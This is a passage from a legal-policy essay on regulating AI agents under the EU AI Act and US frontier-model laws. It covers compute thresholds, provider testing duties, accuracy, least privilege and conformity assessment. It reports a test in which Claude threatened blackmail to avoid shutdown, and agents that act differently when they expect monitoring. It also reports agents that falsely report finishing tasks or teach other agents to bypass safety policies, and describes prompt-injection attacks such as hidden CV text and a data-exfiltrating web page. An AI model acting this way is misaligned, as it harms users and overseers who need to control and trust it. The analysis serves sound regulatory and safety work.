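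The AI Act already recognises these factors in one place, Article 7. When the Commission is deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, it must consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily somebody can correct or reverse the outcome. The Act does not use these factors to decide the tier of a particular agent.

It would make sense to keep purpose as the test for software that judges people, and to add a separate duty for agents that can take seriously harmful actions against outsiders without anyone's approval. It would fit best with the deployer, which grants the permissions and keeps the backups. A shop would have to check that it could restore customer records before letting its agent delete them, and the agent's provider would have to supply a way to withhold that permission. The duty would apply whether or not the shop's use appeared in Annex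 III. It would have given the buyer in the kettle recall a good chance of getting her record back.

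## Extra duties for the most capable models

The coding agent that can erase a company's database usually falls outside the high-risk class, but the provider of its model may still have extra duties. The AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Whether a model belongs in this tier does not depend on whether it is used in a refund agent or a chat window. The duties have applied since August 2025.

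### How a model enters the tier

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk significantly affects the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. Because nobody can measure all of this directly, Article 51 starts by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

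A common rule of thumb is to estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens is just above the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and number of users. Point (e) also lists test results, level of autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

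The criterion on tools is awkward to apply because a model has few tools of its own. The model company may supply web search, but a shop that uses the model connects the payment service. The Commission would have to judge a model partly by the tools customers are likely to give it, which is a sensible reading of the criterion, though the text does not say so explicitly.

### Training computation and the ability to act

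Training computation has advantages as a test for which models should have extra duties. A provider can estimate it before training begins, and it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. Models trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable across many tasks.

The number of operations used to train a model is a much poorer guide to what an agent can do. Suppose two shops use the same model. One puts it in a chat window, while the other gives it the order database, the payment service and a memory of past cases. Only the second shop's model can pay out money, but the number of training operations is the same for both.

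The count also leaves out the computation a model uses at run time. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model that writes a million tokens during a long coding job uses about 2 × 10^17 operations, one fifty-millionth of the EU threshold. Even if a company let the agent work ten times as long, or ran several copies and kept the best result, the extra computation would be tiny next to the training run.

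Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The threshold counts the extra training behind some of their improvement, but not the longer work on each problem.

The later success of Anthropic's shop-running agent cannot show how much tools contribute, because Anthropic had improved the model as well as the tools.

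### The American thresholds and the Claude models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which are broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a newer one in Illinois because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

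Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The American thresholds may already miss much of what they were written to catch, depending on whether Anthropic and the laws count the same operations. California counts those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, teaches models much of what makes them useful as agents, so the comparison would be invalid if Kaplan's figure left it out.

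The figure apparently includes it, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold. This is less certain for models made by training an earlier version further, because California's count appears to include the earlier run and Anthropic's might not.

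The same conclusion holds in New York unless its act counts computation beyond the model's own training. In the EU, Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, so the same model can have a higher total there than in California. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but well above the EU's. Kaplan's statement therefore gives little reason to think that Anthropic's leading models have dropped out of the EU tier.

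It also doesn't take Anthropic out of SB 53. Under the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology, anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer, so a single model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but another company in the same position might not.

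backslashN takes the news as a bad sign for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since capable models may soon need less computation than anyone watches for. Nesov is less sure, because much depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that matching Claude Fable 5.0 with this year's more efficient methods would still take about 10^26 operations.

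Replacing computation with another single number would not solve the problem for agents. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, it would indicate even less than total training computation does about how well a model uses tools.

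The compute thresholds are a reasonable first filter for finding the companies that regulators should look at, but they need a supplement because they do not measure what a model can do once it has tools. The EU already has one in Annex XIII, which sets out criteria for designating individual models, provided that the Commission uses it. The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 figure without a new law. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to designate a single model. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but only the legislature can change them.

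### What the model's provider must do

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. Article 55(1)(b) requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. "Use" is broad enough to cover agents that other firms build. Article 55 also requires the provider to protect the model from theft and to report serious incidents.

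The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these short provisions into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, and is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content. A provider that follows it can use it to show compliance. The chapter names four risks that every provider in this tier must examine:

- The model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
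- People could lose control of the model.
- The model could carry out or assist cyberattacks.
- The model could manipulate people in harmful ways.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks that its model might create. It then gathers evidence, works through scenarios and estimates the possible harm. It compares the result with risk levels it has defined, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed and for later improvements in the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

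The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

Competition could weaken the rule on unacceptable risks. Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might release a riskier model if its competitors have already released unsafe ones. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories of the Code in July. The Office would allow a company to invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Even so, companies would be most tempted to invoke these clauses when several of them are lowering their safety standards at once.

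### Testing the model as an agent

Under the Code, providers have to test models in ways that bring out what they can do in practice, including with tools and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). In a test for cyberattacks, a provider might give the model a command line, a practice network and several days to work. A written exam would misjudge a model that explains an attack perfectly but gets stuck carrying it out, or one that explains it badly but succeeds by reading error messages and trying again.

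Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows what such tests can find. Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated firm. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Asking Claude whether blackmail is wrong would probably not have revealed that it would do this. Because the situation was artificial, the experiment is weak evidence of how often an agent would do the same at work.

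The provider's duties continue after release. The AI Office told signatories in July that the required monitoring can include analysing how people use a model and how it behaves in use, Uuk reports. If coding agents built on a model began deleting backups, for example, the provider might see the pattern in the commands that passed through its servers, but it would usually not see what happened in the customer's database afterwards. If customers ran a downloaded copy of the model themselves, the provider might see none of this.

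Gardhouse and colleagues criticise much of the Act but consider these duties its most significant response to agents' unreliable behaviour. This is mainly because the Code combines demanding tests, scenarios, outside evaluators and repeated reassessment, so a provider can look for problems that appear only over a long task. They also think model companies have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, because model companies decide when to release a capability and who gets access to it.

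California requires less than the EU. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislating further, with public bodies checking what companies claim. By November, California's government wanted stricter rules, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends state standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment. These would bring California closer to the EU's approach and in some respects go beyond it.

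### What the tests and safeguards miss

Even a thorough test can make a model seem safer than it is. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Anthropic's researchers did not foresee the tricks customers would use on the agent running its shop. Outside evaluations at fixed intervals can also easily miss misuse that develops slowly between them.

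The safeguards have a similar weakness. A filter can block a request for instructions to build a weapon. It is much less useful when an attacker hijacks a financial adviser agent and uses it to steer a user towards bad decisions over several weeks, because each piece of advice looks reasonable by itself. Limiting who can use a powerful model helps at first, but it gives the provider no control over the agents that approved customers then build.

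The safeguards that the Code lists for agents, such as identifiers, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, are optional. This is reasonable while the techniques are new, since a required technique might turn out not to work. It also means that a regulator who thinks a provider should have used identifiers has to show that the provider's other measures were inadequate.

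Article 55(1)(a) and (b) work as written for systemic risks, because providers can follow them and testing a model with tools addresses how agents cause harm. But the safeguards for agents need a supplement, which the AI Office could provide by specifying when a provider must either use one of the listed measures or explain why it has not.

Most harms from agents never reach this tier, even if the agent runs on one of the most capable models. Deleting one buyer's order record is serious for her, but it does not significantly affect the EU market or society. If the same fault deleted records at ten thousand shops, the effect might be large enough. A provider could still object that much weaker models also delete records by mistake, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a risk must meet every part of the legal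 definition.

Discrimination and invasions of privacy raise the same difficulty. Neither is among the Code's four named risks, so a provider must address them under Article 55 only if they qualify as systemic. Researchers have found that software based on language models can disadvantage job applicants because of their race or gender, and a model does not need to be near the frontier to do that. An applicant rejected by such an agent has to rely on the rules for high-risk systems, whatever model the agent runs on.

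## Requirements on accuracy, robustness and security

Article 15 of the AI Act is the high-risk rule that deals most directly with whether an agent does its job well. From December 2027 it will bind providers of high-risk systems in listed fields, including recruitment agents. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.
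- Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.
- Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- Paragraph 4 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.
- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit the system's vulnerabilities.

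The Act gives no figures, so the provider has to work out what level is appropriate.

### Accuracy needs a right answer

Paragraph 3 suits a credit-scoring system because the provider can later compare the system's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. The comparison is incomplete, since a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, but it gives buyers a figure they can use.

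Many jobs that companies give to agents have no such answer. Gardhouse and colleagues use the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is plainly correct. The recruitment agent has a similar problem, because a company that hires one of forty applicants never learns how the other thirty-nine would have done. The provider could compare the agent's rankings with recruiters' past choices, but accuracy would then mean agreement with those recruiters, and an agent that copied their prejudices would score well.

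Some of the recruitment agent's tasks do have right answers, such as reading an applicant's dates of employment and inviting the right person to an interview. A provider can declare an accuracy figure for each of these tasks, but a buyer who sees "99% accurate" may wrongly assume that the figure also covers the ranking.

The coming standards may not solve this. The supporting standards that Nannini and colleagues list cover logging, computer vision, language processing, and tasks such as classification and recommendation. None is mainly about whether a series of actions achieved its goal.

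An agent can also get the right result in an unacceptable way. If a shop judges its refund agent by the number of complaints it closes, the agent may score well by paying everyone who complains. Asking the agent to explain itself is not a reliable check. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may differ from the reasoning that shaped its behaviour.

### How small errors add up

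Even when every step has a right answer, accuracy per step is a poor measure of accuracy over a long task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
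|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Steps are independent when a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that completely misunderstands one job in a hundred, gets all 50 steps of it wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other 99 has a success rate of 99% per step and completes 99% of its jobs. If the same number of mistakes were spread out so that no job contained more than one, they would spoil half of all jobs. For 50-step jobs, a success rate of 99% per step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 50% to 99%.

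Real agents' mistakes probably tend to cluster. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step three will do most of the later steps for the wrong customer. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more jobs free of mistakes but makes each failed job much worse. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the agent in the table's middle row caught nine mistakes out of ten before they did any harm, its success rate on 50 independent steps would rise from 61% to 95%.

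A buyer can't work out from accuracy per step how well an agent will perform on a complete job. The provider has to measure performance on complete jobs of realistic length, and should report the number and severity of failures.

Whether an agent's failures are predictable also matters. Suppose an agent handles 90% of refund requests correctly. If it always fails on orders paid for with gift cards, the shop can send those requests to an employee. If it fails at random, the shop doesn't know which requests to check, and the chance that the agent gets the same request right eight times in a row is only 43%.

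Article 15(1) requires consistency, but the Act doesn't define it. In practice, people measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, who cite *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025). On that measure, an agent that fails at random on a tenth of its requests every month is perfectly consistent. Better measures are still hard to devise. Gardhouse and colleagues cite recent studies of the problem, including *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026).

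Article 15(3) works as written for a credit score. For agents with long or open-ended tasks, it works only if a standard adds completion rates for whole tasks and a measure of how much results vary between attempts.

### Robustness beyond technical faults

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best fit for agents, because it requires stable behaviour under changing conditions and doesn't depend on there being a right answer. They object that the Act treats it mainly as a problem of technical faults. Typical measures are a backup system that takes over when a component fails, a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its result, and an automatic shutdown.

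They give an example that such measures would not have prevented: pricing algorithms at German petrol stations adapted to one another and raised margins at drivers' expense. The algorithms had not malfunctioned, and a backup copy would have set the same prices.

Article 15(4) is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests. It covers errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", and mentions backups only as one possible solution. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a regulator could read it to require resilience when several agents interact. It would still be hard to call the petrol prices an error, since the stations benefited from higher margins.

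The value of a backup checker also depends on whether its errors are independent of the first checker's. If one checker misses 10% of an agent's mistakes and another independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the same model, it is likely to miss the same mistakes, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 10%. A few lines of ordinary code that compare each refund with the price on the order may be a better second check, because the code fails for different reasons than the model.

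For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) concentrates on feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent's memory can cause errors in other ways. A customer might persuade the refund agent that the shop always pays double for late deliveries, and the agent might save this as a rule and apply it for months. The rule is false rather than biased in the usual sense, and it is doubtful whether storing a note counts as learning. Article 9 could partly address such errors because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

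### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's experiment with having its model Claude run a small shop is a good test of these measures, although Article 15 wouldn't apply because selling snacks is not a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic asked Claude to stock a vending machine in the company's office with things employees would want, set the prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Anthropic intended this as a routine evaluation, not a stress test.

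Claude did several parts of the job well. It noticed demand for speciality drinks, found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. But it had lost money by the end of the month. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost, gave employees large discounts when they asked, and failed to notice that they were exploiting its prices. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When somebody told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

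The improved second-phase system, which had an AI "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. The table covers both phases.

| What Claude did | Which Article 15 measure could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Accuracy, by comparing each price with the cost |
| Gave discounts to employees who asked | Robustness, if testers kept asking |
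| Offered to deliver in person | Accuracy of its statements, but only in a test long enough for the behaviour to appear |
| Tried to contact security | Robustness, if testers watched what it did after a correction |
| Gave away a PlayStation 5 | Robustness or security, depending on how customers obtained it |
| Ordered live fish | Probably none |

The fish are a difficult case because buying what customers ask for was part of the job. A tester would have had to think of live animals beforehand.

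The newspaper trial raises a bigger problem for Article 15 than the original losses did, because a provider could honestly have declared the good results from Anthropic's offices. Article 15(1) requires consistency over a system's lifetime but doesn't mention consistency between customers. A useful declaration would include who the testers were and whether they were trying to trick the agent.

The benchmarks that Article 15(2) encourages could help. Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods. Earlier models' performance in 2025 is an unreliable guide to how today's models would do in a shop, but its mix of good and bad results is a reason to distrust any single score.

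Some of the losses could have been prevented without better measurement. If the till had rejected prices below cost, Claude could not have sold the cubes at a loss or given away the console, even if a customer had talked it into trying. Limits that hold whatever the model is persuaded to do are also central to the security of agents.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Article 15(5) deals with attacks, and language models have a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. A model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV saying that this candidate deserves first place, the recruitment agent may treat it as an instruction. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, calls this indirect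 prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the system itself.

An agent may carry out instructions hidden in the content it reads. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which hidden text on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to collect a user's login details and code and send them out.

Article 15(5) covers these attacks because it opens with a general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The applicant counts as unauthorised because they may send in a CV but have no authority to change the ranking. The paragraph also lists specific threats, such as tampering with training data and "adversarial examples", which the draft standard defines as inputs with a small alteration, like noise added to a picture. A hidden sentence doesn't fit that definition well, but the list isn't exhaustive.

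### An instruction and a missing permission

Nannini and colleagues argue that telling an agent not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. An attacker's text may override it, or the model may disregard it for reasons nobody foresaw.

Security engineers would instead make the deletion impossible. An agent that summarises a person's email needs to read the inbox, so the email service should let it read messages but refuse its requests to send or delete them. Then, even if the model misunderstands or obeys an attacker, it cannot delete any messages. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

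Something outside the model has to refuse actions the agent isn't allowed to take. An agent without a "delete" tool can still delete data if it has a command line and a password with full rights to the database. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to restrict open-ended abilities such as running any code the model writes.

They also want the agent's rights to depend on who is asking. The refund agent may be able to read every order in the shop, but a customer should only be able to see their own. If the agent looks up a stranger's address because a customer asked for it, the customer has used the agent's rights to get information they shouldn't have access to. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that outsiders can misuse in this way.

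Permissions can also change during a task. An agent might lose the ability to make payments as soon as it opens an email from an unknown sender, and get it back when it starts a new task. Login details that are valid for only one action also limit what the agent can do.

### "Agents of Chaos"

The best evidence for these precautions in Nannini and colleagues' paper comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues red-teamed (adversarially tested) agents that were already running and had a command line, an email account and a memory that lasted between sessions.

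According to Nannini and colleagues' summary of the results, agents ran destructive commands on their host computers, obeyed people who were not their owners and allowed partial system takeovers. The testers also found that someone could fake an agent's identity. Some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. In another case, a compromised agent taught other agents to bypass their safety policies.

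The testers were looking for failures, so the study can't show how often agents fail in normal use, but it does show which failures least privilege would prevent. An agent without the right to run a destructive command can't run it for anyone. Limiting permissions only partly solves the problem of agents obeying strangers, because an agent also needs a dependable way to recognise its owner. Least privilege doesn't prevent false reports, which someone can discover only by checking the system itself. To stop bad behaviour from spreading between agents, a company would have to control what they can send one another.

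### Is least privilege enough?

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's security requirement in Article 15(5), which they miscite as Article 15(4), carries over to agents if providers enforce least privilege outside the model. Much of this is convincing, because the paragraph requires technical solutions suited to the circumstances and the risks, and an agent's permissions are among the most important of those circumstances. Limiting permissions also reduces the damage from attacks not yet invented. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, a project of a group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, likewise recommends placing controls outside the model, where actions are carried out.

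Their argument is weaker for harm an agent can do with permissions it needs. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so an attacker who deceives it can get one. A limit of €50 caps each loss but doesn't prevent it. A survey by Kim and colleagues found that existing defences don't stop agents from doing harm within their permitted scope. Nannini and colleagues cite this survey and suggest that controls outside the model are designed to close the gap. Such controls can narrow it, but somebody can still try to misuse any useful power the agent has.

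The recruitment agent is the clearest example of this limit. Least privilege would do little against the most obvious attack, the hidden sentence in the CV, because the agent has almost no permissions to take away and the sentence targets the ranking itself. The provider would need other measures, such as removing invisible text, comparing rankings with and without suspicious passages, and testing the agent with manipulated CVs.

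Like the Cyber Resilience Act, Article 15(5) covers only attacks, so it wouldn't apply when a coding agent deletes a database because it misread a genuine request. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would prevent that loss too, so a regulator might also derive least privilege from Article 15(4), which requires technical and organisational measures against errors. That reading would be at least as valuable as the one Nannini and colleagues propose, because it would cover ordinary mistakes. It still wouldn't apply to most coding agents, because they are not high-risk.

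Strict permissions make an assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't reply to messages. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis of prompt injection that found no existing defence that is at once highly trustworthy, highly useful and fast. Companies will be tempted to grant broad permissions for convenience, and the provider can't fully prevent this if the deployer controls the accounts. Asking a person to approve risky actions is another option, but it also has difficulties.

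### What the draft standard has settled

The draft prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5). It defines both kinds of prompt injection, includes a clause on threats to generative models, and requires security testing. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

Whether providers must enforce least privilege is much less certain. Nannini and colleagues, who consulted a working draft from January 2026, report that it included an email agent with read-only access as an example and listed open-ended code execution as a risk. But in the May version, none of the headings mentions permissions or tools, and the clause on generative models takes up about a page at most, compared with about two for training-data poisoning.

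The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Security engineers restricted programs' permissions long before language models existed, so a provider could argue that least privilege is conventional cybersecurity and falls outside the draft. That would be unfortunate, because an agent's permissions matter especially when its model is easy to mislead. ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document, addresses prompt injection and the misuse of privileges through chains of tools, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

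For now, prEN 18282 creates no such presumption either. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the draft's comment period and 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The German comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the national standards body. In October the European Commission officially cited a quality management standard (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), but that standard doesn't cover Article 15's requirements.

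Article 15(5) therefore works for agents only if it is supplemented. Its general duty covers hidden instructions, but a provider could claim to meet it with a strongly worded prompt and a round of tests, so the standard, prEN 18282, needs to require permission limits that the model cannot override. That requirement may be delayed, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some late AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful consultation, with any comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition may lack a clear rule on permissions even if experts asked for one during the consultation.

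## Conformity assessment before sale and after the agent changes

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a recruitment agent will have to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that it meets Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but this rule is harder to apply to an agent that also changes between releases.

### From risk analysis to CE marking

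The work starts with the risk management system required by Article 9. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, and takes measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It also tests the AI system against thresholds set in advance. A recruitment agent, for example, might rank applicants with career breaks too low. The provider could test it on pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, and decide beforehand how large a difference in rank to accept.

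Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring the product. One of these procedures must cover modifications. The provider also writes technical documentation, which describes the system, its test results, the outside software it works with and any changes planned in advance.

Article 43 determines who checks compliance with the Act. In every Annex III field except biometrics, the provider does the check itself. It confirms that its quality management meets Article 17, compares the documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The provider of a biometric system needs an outside body to do the check unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. An agent in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the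 procedure for that product.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. No authority inspects a recruitment agent before it goes on sale.

### One finished standard

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a published harmonised standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only with that citation.

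By December 2026 one of the main standards had reached that stage. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the others as still under development in July.

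| Subject | Article of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Published and officially cited |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Draft; German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Data quality and bias (prEN 18284 and prEN 18283) | 10 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, in three parts) | 12 to 14 | Drafts in July 2026 |
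| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | 43 | Draft in July 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They have almost certainly missed that target for the risk management standard, since DIN (2026) was still collecting German comments on it in November. The European trade union confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the drafters sent this standard to the Commission with a revised scope before the public could comment. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis that counted over 400 requests to reconsider parts of it.

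The finished standard, EN 18286, covers the company more than the agent. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite that is not specific to any sector. Under the standard, a provider must identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose how to meet each one. Until the other standards are ready, the provider has to work out those methods itself, with no presumption that they are good enough. Nannini and colleagues warn against relying on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 instead, because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people outside it.

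Even when it is finished, the risk management standard will leave providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. DIN's *AI Risk Management* explains that they must set objective criteria, but that the standard does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard and accept quite different gaps between the shortlisting rates of men and women.

### A website the provider does not control

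Suppose a job requires a professional licence, and the recruitment agent checks each applicant's licence on a public register. The check worked when the provider tested it. After the register's website is redesigned, the agent starts reading expired licences as valid, even though neither the provider nor the employer has changed anything.

The conformity assessment covers the provider's system and how it connects to outside software, but not a public register that the agent consults. The technical documentation must describe those connections, but the tests can only show how the agent behaved with the register as it was when they were run. The provider can sign an agreement with a company that supplies a tool for the agent, and Article 25(4) requires one for tools built into a high-risk system, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. But it will rarely have an agreement with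 the operator of a public register, and never with the owners of every website an applicant links to in a CV.

The same problem arises when one AI system depends on another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that uses one system's risk score to set another's alarm thresholds. In what may be a routine update, the provider of the risk score makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Although nobody has changed the alarm system, it now receives scores on a different scale from the one its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse.

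There is a good case that Article 9 already covers this, because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to evaluate new ones that appear in their monitoring data. The draft standard's scope, as quoted on the Finnish standards body's page *prEN 18228* (SFS, 2026), also includes monitoring whether the provider's controls work. The provider of the recruitment agent should therefore notice the misread licences and fix the fault. It could also have prevented the problem by making the agent stop and ask a person whenever a page had an unexpected layout.

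But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which leaves other outside influences largely untouched. If a job board shows an advertisement mostly to men, the pool of applicants is skewed before the agent reads any CVs. The provider can warn the employer about this, and perhaps add a tool that reports who is applying, but it cannot change the job board. Article 9 works as written for the register, because the remedy lies in the agent's design, but it does much less about the job board.

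Article 9 also doesn't determine when the original assessment stops being valid. The redesigned register probably doesn't count as a change to the AI system, so the provider has to repair the agent but may not have to assess it again.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

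The idea comes from older product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules last revised in 2022, has a test for software. As Nannini and colleagues set it out, a software change creates a new product if three conditions are all met:

- The change modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
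- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide and the AI Act can lead to different results. If an update makes a recruitment agent's rankings fairer and creates no new hazard, it does not meet the Blue Guide's second condition, so the updated agent is not a new product. Under Article 3(23), the update arguably still "affects" compliance, although for the better. Discouraging such updates would be odd, so the sensible reading is that a change affects compliance only if it might make compliance worse. The provider still has to test the update to find out whether it might.

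Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test fits agents poorly because it was written for separate software updates, while an agent can change continuously. They also find it unclear whether anyone makes an agent "available" again when the same installed copy starts to behave differently. Article 43(4) of the AI Act largely settles that point by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer.

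Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, a new assessment doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected.

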